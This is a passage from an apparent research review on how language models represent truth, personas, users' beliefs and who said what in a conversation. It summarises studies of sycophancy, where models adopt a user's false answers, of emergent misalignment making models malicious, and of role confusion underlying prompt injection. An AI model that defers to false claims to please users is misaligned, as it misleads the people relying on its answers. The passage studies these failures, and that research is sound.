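Character training went further, producing models that defended most claims people of the era believed and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Thorough enough training can apparently turn a persona from a role the model plays into something closer to an outlook.

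The result for emergent misalignment is harder to interpret because the misaligned models also defended false statements about neutral subjects at high rates, so the challenge partly measured stubbornness. The probe was more specific, as its scores rose for falsehoods about atrocities but hardly moved for neutral ones. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's view of the world. They point out that the truth direction rotated in the misaligned model, to a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original, where 1 means no change. However, character training rotated it further, to 0.40, while shifting the scores less, so rotation alone is a poor sign of a changed worldview.

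Another of their results is directly relevant to Alice. A separate probe distinguished era-believed statements from era-false ones with 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model seems to represent "people used to believe this" separately from "this is true". But the probe may instead have detected a difference in style, since superseded theories don't read like claims that were never plausible.

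### When a conversation changes what looks true

A probe that works at the start of a conversation may stop working later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers, and recorded the activations at the word "yes" or "no". They trained a probe to recognise the factual answer. For each question, they subtracted the other answer's score from the factual answer's score, then added up these differences to get the margin. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3.

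The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, meaning the probe scored the false answers as factual. The model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%. This suggested that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. The researchers therefore trained a better probe on questions from both ordinary conversations and opposite day.

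The better probe failed in longer conversations, but only on the subject under discussion. In one conversation, an AI gradually came to claim that it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about consciousness or chakras but stayed positive throughout for general science questions. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero, though it still answered 95% of the general questions correctly.

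The researchers replayed both conversations as though Gemma had written them, but a conversation that Gemma really took part in had a similar effect. When the script was an argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with each speaker, and a belief that did this would fail any test of stability. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its knowledge had not fundamentally changed.

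Another of their tests is closer to the case of the novel's narrator. The representations hardly changed after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious AI with the same name as the model, but still much less than in the conversations. The content of a story therefore matters less than whether the text presents the model as sincerely asserting it.

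The results of the two studies seem to conflict, since Darwin's persona barely moved the truth scores and the chakra conversation reversed them. One difference is that the chakra conversation contained many claims about chakras in the model's own voice, whereas Darwin's system prompt identified him but contained no arguments for the aether. Neither study varied this directly, but it would be easy to do so by having a model play Darwin through a long discussion of the aether and measuring the truth scores after each reply.

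Truth probes are therefore less useful as lie detectors than they first appear. An unsupervised probe like the one Burns and colleagues proposed did worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation, and it was unreliable even on general ones. Steering a model along a fixed direction could also have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they could not show that these representations caused the answer. The shifts were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and small in a 4-billion-parameter one, which suggests the problem may grow with scale.

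### What a model knows about its own ignorance

If a model has beliefs, we can find out about them by asking only if the model can represent what it does and doesn't know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models with a game in which the model is one of the characters. Players see objects go into containers and people walk in and out of a room. The model then learns which player has to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can pass, or it can give up half a point to ask someone for information or tell someone something.

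Suppose the model sees a ball go into a bag and then leaves the room while others stay. Someone may have swapped the ball, so the model is meant to ask a teammate who stayed. In a matching scenario, the teammate leaves and the text describes the swap, so the model should tell the teammate what the bag now contains.

Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any part of the game. The best newer ones matched people at tracking what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. With written reasoning, several models reached human level on both.

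The scoring makes the failure ambiguous, because a model could pass to maximize its expected score. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the ball is still in the bag, passing earns 0.7 points on average, while asking earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Ackerman also asked six models directly about the players' knowledge, with no points at stake. On average, they were right about the teammate's knowledge 95% of the time and about their own 61.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98% and 52.5%. When Ackerman listed what each player knew, the models' choices about their own ignorance improved from 53% correct to 92%, so they had understood the rules.

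The comparison has another weakness. The text describes the missed change when the teammate is out of date but not when the model is, so the model has to consider an event that nobody has mentioned. The models may therefore have trouble with unmentioned events rather than with judging whether their own beliefs are out of date. The ten people who played the game did well despite the same asymmetry, so it doesn't excuse the models, but it leaves the cause uncertain. Testing whether models recognize that a third player might be out of date, again with no change described, would help separate these two explanations.

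A model's statement that it knows something is weak evidence about its beliefs. The reasoning models that failed sometimes referred to themselves as "you", as if the player were somebody else. Those that wrote "I" did better up to a point, but heavy use of "I" tended to come with repeated claims to know things.

### Who holds the belief?

These experiments leave open whether the beliefs belong to the model, the persona or nobody. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, recommend describing everything a chatbot does as role play. We can then say that the character "believes" something without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. On this view, the physician believes in corrupted air as Hamlet believes in ghosts, and the default assistant is another character. We would expect the back-and-forth in the scripted argument about consciousness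 if the model were only playing characters.

The view is harder to square with how the model plays Darwin. If it were only playing a part, it should defend Darwin's belief in the aether as firmly as his true beliefs, and it doesn't. Shanahan has also argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people track the truth because it helps them do that.

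Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author. The model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as we would to a character in a novel, but they are more cautious about attributing them to the model that writes the character. Part of their evidence is that assistants sometimes talk like the humans in their training data. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Models also use many of the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters.

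The author comparison may explain the probe results. When a user asks for a medieval physician, the Assistant, itself a character written by the model, plays the physician. If truth probes mostly track what the Assistant takes to be true, then playing Darwin should barely affect them, because the Assistant is only acting, and a story about the sun should not affect them either. The probe results should change when a conversation leads the Assistant itself to believe in chakras, or when training makes the Assistant malicious. This fits most of the findings. It fits the scripted argument less well, because no single Assistant is behind the two speakers who take turns claiming and denying consciousness. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the personas explain, and whether the underlying model might have goals of its own.

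Both theories assume that the boundaries between characters are reasonably firm, but knowledge may leak across them. Stories rarely mention details that don't matter. If a text says that Ben secretly painted the cup, Anna is probably about to find out, so a model can predict her next words better by using something she doesn't know. Training an assistant may add to the problem, because trainers reward a correct answer even if the simulated character had no way of knowing it. The model may learn that its persona knows whatever anyone in the text knows, which would make it hard for the persona to say "I don't know". Such leaks would produce both egocentric and altercentric errors. Ackerman's results are compatible with this, but the game doesn't show that another player's knowledge leaked into the model's.

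In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets aside the question of whether models have real beliefs. By his definition, a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief. A model that keeps writing code for Linux quasi-believes that it is working on a Linux machine, regardless of what happens inside it. He thinks the holder of these quasi-beliefs is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. A new conversation would therefore have a new holder, even with identical weights.

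Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that the definition is too broad. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about those users. Congdon thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. For judging honesty, deciding how much behaviour to interpret is a more pressing problem. The system quasi-believes in corrupted air if we interpret only the physician's lines, but it probably doesn't if we also include its retreat when challenged and the advice it gives to a user who is really ill.

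As we include a wider range of behaviour, a quasi-belief comes closer to what guides a model across personas. What guides the model across personas is the most useful standard for honesty, and we can apply it without deciding whether the belief is real. By this standard, the narrator's "Sydney" is not evidence of what the model believes. The physician's "corrupted air" is not the model's belief if it comes from a prompt, but enough character training may make it one to a degree. The default assistant's answers are the best guide we have, provided they stay the same when we reword the question, mildly challenge the answer or start a new conversation. The claim about the navy blue blazer would presumably not recur in a new conversation.

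## When the user's belief and the model's belief are confused

When a user states a belief, the model has another view to keep separate from its own. Suppose the user says the cup is blue, and the model would otherwise say it is red. The model might deny that the user thinks the cup is blue, which is an egocentric error if the model has attributed its own view to the user. Or it might call the cup blue because the user does, which is an altercentric error if the user's view influenced the answer without serving as evidence. Researchers have found both kinds of answer in many models, but a model could give either one while still keeping the two views separate.

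### Denying what the user has just said

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a benchmark that includes simple questions such as "I believe that the cup is blue. Do I believe that the cup is blue?" The researchers started with 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half were true, and the other half were made false by changing a key detail. They put each sentence into 13 types of question, which gave 13,000 questions in all. Some ask whether the sentence is true. Others state that the user, or someone called James or Mary, believes the sentence, and then ask whether that person believes it. The correct answer to these is "yes" even if the sentence is false.

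When the sentence was false, the models confirmed a third person's belief 80.7% of the time and the user's belief only 54.4% of the time.

A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives the average drop in accuracy from true to false beliefs. Newer models are those from GPT-4o (May 2024) onwards.

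| Whose belief | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ("I believe that…") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Someone else's ("Mary believes that…") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Newer models had almost stopped making this mistake about Mary's beliefs, but they still made it nearly as often about the user's. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that they confirmed 95% of third-person false beliefs and 62.6% of first-person ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on the user's true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Guessing among the three options ("yes", "no" and "undeterminable") would give 33%, so something other than uncertainty made DeepSeek R1 reject the right answer.

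Some press accounts reported this finding backwards. The summary at the top of Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* says that the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", but the press release below it says that they corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. A model that failed to correct false beliefs might be sycophantic, but the models in this study did almost the opposite.

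James Zou, the study's senior author, has described the error in two ways. In Dolan's article, a user says they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, and the model replies, "you don't really believe that", which is a false statement about the user. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, the user asks what fraction of our brains they believe we use, and the model asks for more context and explains that the 10% figure is a myth. This reply doesn't answer the question, but it contains nothing false and doesn't attribute the correct figure to the user, as an egocentric error would. A multiple-choice "no" could represent either reply.

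### Wrong holder or wrong question?

People rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, so a model may answer a more sensible question instead, such as "Am I right?" Or the model may interpret the question correctly but have a trained tendency to correct falsehoods, which Dolan says the researchers suspect. It may also fail to track whose belief it is.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) put KaBLE's first-person question to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions and added instructions about fact-checking. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when the claim was false.

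| Expression | No instruction | Must fact-check | Must not fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The instruction came after the user's statement, so it could not have changed what the model recorded while reading it. In most of the cases that the instruction fixed, the model must already have had the user's belief available. Even telling models that they *may* fact-check helped somewhat (48.3% to 56.8% for the first group), perhaps because it presented the check as separate from the question.

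The models' written reasoning also suggests that they fact-check the claim. About 43% of sampled responses consisted mainly of checking it. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

But the correct answer is always "yes", so an instruction that made the models agree with everything would also raise their scores. Nguyen and Salim did not test questions whose correct answer is "no", such as "I believe that p. Do I not believe that p?" They did control for this bias in another experiment, where they reduced the model's attention to the claim while it answered. They subtracted 2 from the relevant attention scores, which multiplies the weights by exp(−2), or about 0.14, before the model rescales them to sum to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the user's false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy on whether the same claims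 were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects.

The models did 28 percentage points better on true claims than on false ones when the verb was "believe", but 14 points worse when it was "seriously doubt". A model that checks the claim would show this pattern, because it would accept doubts about false claims and reject doubts about true ones. But so would a model that reported its own doubts as the user's.

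Tests that state the user's confidence as a percentage separate the two explanations better. If a user says "I am 0% confident that p" and p is true, a model that reports its own attitude should answer "no", because it is confident of p. Yet the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time, and usually over 90%, at every level from 0% to 80% confidence, whether or not the claim was true. Stating a number seems to make it clear that the question is about the user. This also counts against the explanation that models cannot help correcting the user, since a clearer question should not stop them from doing so. At 100% confidence the problem returned. Accuracy fell by 18% to 48% on false claims and hardly changed on true ones.

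The largest gap, 50 points for "vaguely remember", may partly reflect the meaning of the verb. In ordinary English, people can't remember something that never happened, so "no" is a defensible answer when the claim is false. "Really" may also lead to more "no" answers by making the question sound like a challenge. According to Dolan, Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 94.2% of false beliefs when the question was "Do I believe…?" and 63.6% when it was "Do I really believe…?"

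One version of the wrong-holder explanation would account for the gap between "I" and "Mary". Models use "I" for themselves, so a model might take "Do I believe that p?" to be about its own beliefs, in which case "no" would be correct. It couldn't make that mistake with "Mary". But if this were the cause, it is hard to see why forbidding fact-checking would help so much. A more direct test would be to have the user say their name is Anna and then ask, "Does Anna believe that p?" The fact-checking explanation also accounts for the gap, since the model can correct the user but not Mary, who isn't in the conversation.

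On this evidence, the model fails most often on KaBLE because it misreads the question, not because it attaches a belief to the wrong person. The routing could still be at fault, because a router that selects the facts when the question is about a belief would produce the same answers, and a clearer instruction might correct that selection. Researchers could check whether the belief router that Steele, Wen and Han found activates on KaBLE questions, and whether it does so less often when the model answers "no".

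The results for Qwen 3.5 show that the weakness persists in some models from 2026, but Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, mostly recognise that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is an odd thing to assert. However, the models seemed to apply a rule learned from text instead of reasoning about the speaker's belief.

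A model can acknowledge a belief without endorsing it. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School recommends that a model first recognize what the user believes and then check whether it is true. The model could then reply, "Yes, you believe that, but it's a myth."

### Adopting the user's answer

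The opposite influence is much easier to produce. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of around 7 billion parameters four-option multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong, but the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. For comparison, a model that is normally right 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly would choose a given wrong option about 13% of the time.

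To find out where the answer changes, the researchers used a method called the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an earlier layer and so shows which answer the model would give if it stopped there. If *l* is the resulting score for an option, the strength of that option at each layer is

(*l* − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score),

which is 1 for the leading option and 0 for the weakest. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten. Without the user's remark, the model came to prefer the correct answer in the later layers. With the remark, the two runs diverged between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer dominated.

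Wang and colleagues found that the model never formed a strong preference for the right answer, whereas "overridden" suggests that it first settles on that answer and then abandons it. The finding makes a late decision to please the user less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the logit lens shows which answer the model is moving towards, and the model might represent the truth in a form that the method can't detect.

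The researchers also copied activations between runs with and without the remark. This reduced agreement with the user by 36% in one direction and raised it to 47% in the other. In Llama, they copied activations at the last layer, 32. By then the model has nearly chosen its answer, so the copied activations may have contained that answer. When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from late layers in their stories about Bob and Carla, those activations also contained the answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the user's belief came to determine the answer.

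When the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor, agreement with the stated belief changed by no more than 4.4% in any model. A model that treats the user's belief as evidence should agree more with the professor. But Llama's activations for users with different levels of expertise were nearly identical, so these models may not have encoded the claim of expertise at all. When the researchers replaced "I am a professor and I believe…" with "A professor… and they believe…", agreement fell in every model. The average difference between first and third person was 13.6%.

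Deference would explain this difference, because the model is trained to please the user. A binding error might also explain it, since the user and the assistant both speak as "I", and a model might therefore mistake the user's belief for its own more easily than a professor's. A model could even have good reason to give "I believe" more weight than "they believe", because the second is hearsay. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

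Its results also may not apply to stronger models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters respond to different ways of expressing a belief and found that larger and instruction-tuned models tended to follow the context less than smaller and base models.

### The user compared with somebody else

If a model changes its answer when the user states a belief, part of the change may be a reasonable response to an opinion, whoever holds it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) estimated this part separately. They asked models for the probability that a negotiation would end in a certain way, that an action was moral, or that people in a given country would find it acceptable. Each question came in three versions: one with no opinion, one with the opinion of someone identified only by a first name, and one with the same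 opinion introduced by "I".

The researchers measured changes in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's stated probability. On this scale, a shift of 0.62 raises a probability of 50% to 65%, and a shift of 0.08 raises it to 52%.

| Model | Shift caused by a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
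| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The user's opinion had an additional effect in every model, but the effect was far smaller in the two commercial models than in the small Llama models. In GPT-4o mini, most of the influence did not depend on the opinion being the user's.

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the user's opinion makes models less rational. They asked each model for its initial probability of an outcome and for how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome, then calculated what the model should conclude by Bayes' rule. Suppose the initial probability is 50%, and the evidence is 80% likely if the outcome occurs and 40% likely if it does not. The model should then conclude

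(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 67%.

When the correct probability is 67%, a model that moves from 75% to 85% after the user says they expect the outcome increases its error from 8 points to 18. A model that moves from 55% to 65% reduces its error from 12 points to 2. In the results, too, sycophancy mostly increased the error in answers that were already too responsive to the evidence and reduced it in answers that were not responsive enough.

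This calculation gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, because the target stays at 67% after the user has spoken. A model that reasonably trusted the user a little would therefore appear to be wrong. The comparison with a third party has a similar weakness, since a user describing a negotiation may know more about it than a stranger identified only by a first name.

*BASIL* also does not distinguish deference from a binding error. Atwell and colleagues define a model's beliefs as the probabilities it states and make no claim about its internal states. A model that outputs 85% in deference to the user would get the same score as one that outputs 85% because it has mistaken the user's confidence for its own.

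### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy, in which a model accepts a user's false claim, is part of a useful tendency to revise answers in response to new information. The model's mistake is to give an unsupported claim too much weight.

The researchers tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on questions that the models normally answered correctly. Each prompt added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. To make the claim convincing, they chose the wrong answer that another model rated most plausible. They then varied who made the claim.

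The models followed the user somewhat more often than they followed a neutral third party, but they followed credible sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy on earlier questions. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

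Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that claimed expertise made almost no difference. Shapira and colleagues' newer study used much stronger models, which may be better at using information about a source. The two studies also described the source differently. A user who claims to be a professor offers only their own word, whereas Shapira and colleagues' prompts presented the source's accuracy as a fact.

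A model can adjust for a person's reliability only if it keeps track of who made the claim. The effect of reliability is therefore the best evidence in any of these studies that models use the source of a claim and don't just absorb its content. But they may also absorb some of the content regardless of its source. Claims from a neutral third party also changed answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models treated these claims as weak evidence or failed to keep them separate from the facts. Testing this would require claims from someone whose opinion has no value as evidence, such as Anna, who is known to have missed the change.

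Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. In one condition, the prompt said that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in the other, it said that only an independent grader would see it. Both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions, although separate tests showed that the models understood who would see the answer. This is evidence against deliberate flattery. But if training has made a model agree with users out of habit, it might still do so when the user won't see the answer.

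If sycophancy is a form of updating, models that resist users should also resist credible sources. The researchers compared the models on a mixture of questions. The models had initially got half of them wrong, and for that half the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also missed many corrections it should have accepted. Instructions to be less sycophantic mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less responsive to credible sources.

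*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) looked for such competition between answers inside Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The prompts attributed a false claim, for instance that the capital of France is New York, to sources such as an encyclopedia or an anonymous Reddit post. While the model reasoned, the researchers repeatedly inserted its activations in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and let the model continue. They counted how often the continuation mentioned Paris and how often it mentioned New York.

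The credibility of the source and instructions to trust the user both affected which answer was dominant. The dominant answer predicted the model's final one, and strengthening one of the two answers changed the outcome as intended in 67% to 85% of cases. Yalon and colleagues call both answers beliefs of the model. But a continuation about New York doesn't show whether the activations represent New York as the capital or only as what the source called the capital, so the method doesn't identify whose belief it is.

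### Removing a thousand weights

To find out whether deference to users and updating on other sources depend on the same parts of a model, Shapira and colleagues looked for individual weights that support sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 sycophantic answers from each model and gave every eligible weight *w* the score

−*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*,

where the loss *ℓ* is higher when the model considers the answer less likely. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −5, for example, scores 0.1, so removing it should make the sycophantic answer less likely. After excluding weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, the researchers set the 1,000 with the highest scores to zero. This was about one in ten million.

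The models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and under types of user pressure that were not used in the selection. Their performance on reading, factual recall and programming hardly changed. They could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they still made some use of the context. But they became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even when these would have corrected a mistake.

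The researchers then selected another 1,000 weights, using only answers in which the model had followed a reliable source. About a third of these weights matched the original selection. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% matched, so the two behaviours overlap substantially but far from completely. A selection based on retrieving facts overlapped much less with the original one.

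The experiment shows that some of the weights behind sycophancy are also used for sources other than the user, but it doesn't show what those weights do. They might help the model judge how well supported a claim is. Or they might carry any answer that someone in the prompt has endorsed into the model's own reply, and a binding error would need a mechanism like this. Giving the altered models stories about characters with false beliefs could distinguish the two possibilities. If the weights only help judge evidence, removing them should not affect how often a model reports a mistaken character's belief as fact.

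### More than one kind of sycophancy

Users also ask for agreement on matters of opinion, where there may be no fact for the model to get wrong. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether giving way on opinions involves the same representations as giving way on facts. In the factual conversations, the user made a false claim, the assistant corrected it, and the user objected. In the opinion conversations, the user stated a strong opinion, the assistant stayed neutral, and the user objected. The researchers compared replies in which the model gave way with replies in which it did not.

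They trained a probe on each type of conversation and tested it on both. In the table, 0.5 is guessing.

| Model | Trained on facts, tested on facts / opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on opinions / facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. The steering directions for the two kinds of sycophancy were also closely aligned in Gemma (a cosine similarity of 0.84) and almost unrelated in Llama (−0.11). In Llama, steering with the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19. Using the two directions separately reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% and factual sycophancy to 9%, compared with 14% and 11% for a combined direction.

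So sycophancy may have no single mechanism, even within one model, and what holds for one model may not hold for another. In the pruning experiment, Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with overpraising a user's work or validating their moral views.

The study by Baez and colleagues doesn't identify which process makes a model give way. They read the activations at the end of the reply, so the probe could have been detecting that the model had just agreed with someone. The user's objection also adds pressure besides repeating their view, so deference is at least as good an explanation as confusion between the user's opinion and the model's.

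### What a model retains about the user

In these experiments, the model mostly has to answer soon after the user states the belief. In a longer conversation, it has to retain the belief or find it again. Kamdar's (2025) blog post *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* studied this in a compressed version of Qwen3 8B. Another model wrote 1,452 conversations around 121 claims, such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". In each conversation, the user accepted the claim, rejected it or was unsure. After three to six turns on unrelated subjects, the user asked a neutral question about the claim.

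At the end of that question, a probe was 81.7% accurate at identifying which of the three views the user had expressed, on claims that were not in its training data. A classifier that used only the words of the text was 57.9% accurate. Another probe was 78.3% accurate at identifying whether the claim was true.

Kamdar then blocked attention from the final position to the user's first message and trained the probes again. Accuracy on the user's view fell to between 38% and 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the truth stayed above 80%. The messages in between could still have carried the user's view forward, but evidently not in a form the probe could decode. The model seems to attend to the user's original statement again when the subject comes back up, much as models do for characters in stories.

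An 8-billion-parameter model can keep the user's view available for several turns, which is harder than keeping it for one sentence. This is another reason to doubt that models deny the user's beliefs on KaBLE because they failed to record them. But Kamdar found no evidence that the model uses this information. Adding the difference between "the user thinks this is true" and "the user thinks this is false" to the activations did not reliably change its replies. The direction of this difference also varied widely between claims (an average cosine similarity of about 0.15). The model may have no general signal for what the user believes, or an 8-billion-parameter model may be too small to have one.

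Users also change their minds. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examines how eight models represent a user's current and earlier requests in conversations about bookings and other services. If a user asks for a restaurant in the north and later says they would prefer the south, "north" is no longer correct but may remain in the activations at the point where the user first mentioned it. A model that uses information from the wrong message could therefore attribute an outdated request to the right person.

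Kamdar's two probes could also help to explain sycophancy, because they measure the user's view and the truth separately. If a model adopts a user's false answer and the truth probe's output changes too, the user has probably changed the model's belief. If the truth probe still gives the right answer, the model is either deferring to the user or confusing the user's belief with its own. This would only work if the probes stayed reliable over a whole conversation, and Lampinen and colleagues' results on chakras and consciousness suggest that truth probes are least reliable on the subject under discussion.

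## Keeping track of who said what in a conversation

To keep a user's beliefs apart from its own, a model usually has to know which words came from the user. Even then, it could be wrong about what the user believes. If the user writes "My sister says the cup is blue", the belief is the sister's. The user may also paste in her email without saying whose it is, or call the cup blue as a joke.

The reverse can happen too. A user who asks where to buy "another blue cup like this one" evidently believes their cup is blue, without having asserted it. A model could represent that belief correctly and later misidentify the assistant as the first to mention the colour.

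### How a transcript marks its speakers

The Llama 3 format marks each role with a header, such as "system" (the application's instructions), "user" or "assistant" (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Role Separation*). Nothing else in the format identifies the writer, so the network has to carry the role from the header to the words that follow.

Other cues to who is speaking usually agree with the header. The system message comes first, users tend to write short, casual requests, and assistants tend to write long, tidy explanations. If these cues predict the speaker well enough during training, the network may learn to rely on them instead of the header. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used probes and found that models represent the role of a passage more by how it sounds than by its label.

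The label can also be a poor guide to who is speaking. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 17,305 entries labelled "user" in the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and found that a person could not plausibly have typed 86.7% of them. Most of those were tool results and template text that the software had labelled "user". A model that treated every such entry as the user's own words would attribute to the user much that they never wrote.

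### Task and position as substitutes for the speaker

Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested what a model learns from training to distinguish the system message from the user's. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message contained a task and the user's message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. In one example, the task is to decide whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes, "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", because the model should classify the question rather than answer it.

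Training improved the model's performance, but its replies hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages. The model had apparently learned which kinds of task the system message usually contains, and treated those tasks as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced the problem.

The researchers then found that the model also relied on position. When they put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction, the model often stopped treating that instruction as the one to follow. In one test with a competing request in the user's message, a few such sentences cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Putting them after the instruction did much less harm. To check whether the sentences' meaning was the cause, the researchers inserted empty tokens instead, or changed only the position numbers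 that the network receives. The model failed in the same way. Training the model with a gap in the position numbers between the two messages made it better at telling the messages apart.

These models had learned from a small, specialised dataset, which may have encouraged shortcuts. The tests also measured which instruction a model followed, and a model can follow the wrong instruction while still recording who gave it.

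### Whose information a model prefers

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, tested whether models favour one speaker when both have supplied the same amount of information. In their conversations, the user and the assistant take turns giving the same objects different colours, or the same letters different numbers. The model then has to give the colour or number. The user speaks last in half of the conversations and the assistant in the other half. The bias score is

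(*N*_user − *N*_assistant) / (*N*_user + *N*_assistant),

where each *N* is the number of answers that match that speaker. A score of 0.8 means that the user's version won 90% of the time.

Among 52 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the strongest bias, with scores close to 0.8. Claude 4 models and GPT-5 had little or none. Open models without instruction training showed no clear bias, instruction-tuned ones favoured the user, and reasoning models were nearly neutral. Further training on human preferences increased the bias. Training on worked reasoning reduced it, and Pan and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model to rely on text it has generated itself. A dataset designed to reduce sycophancy made only a slight difference.

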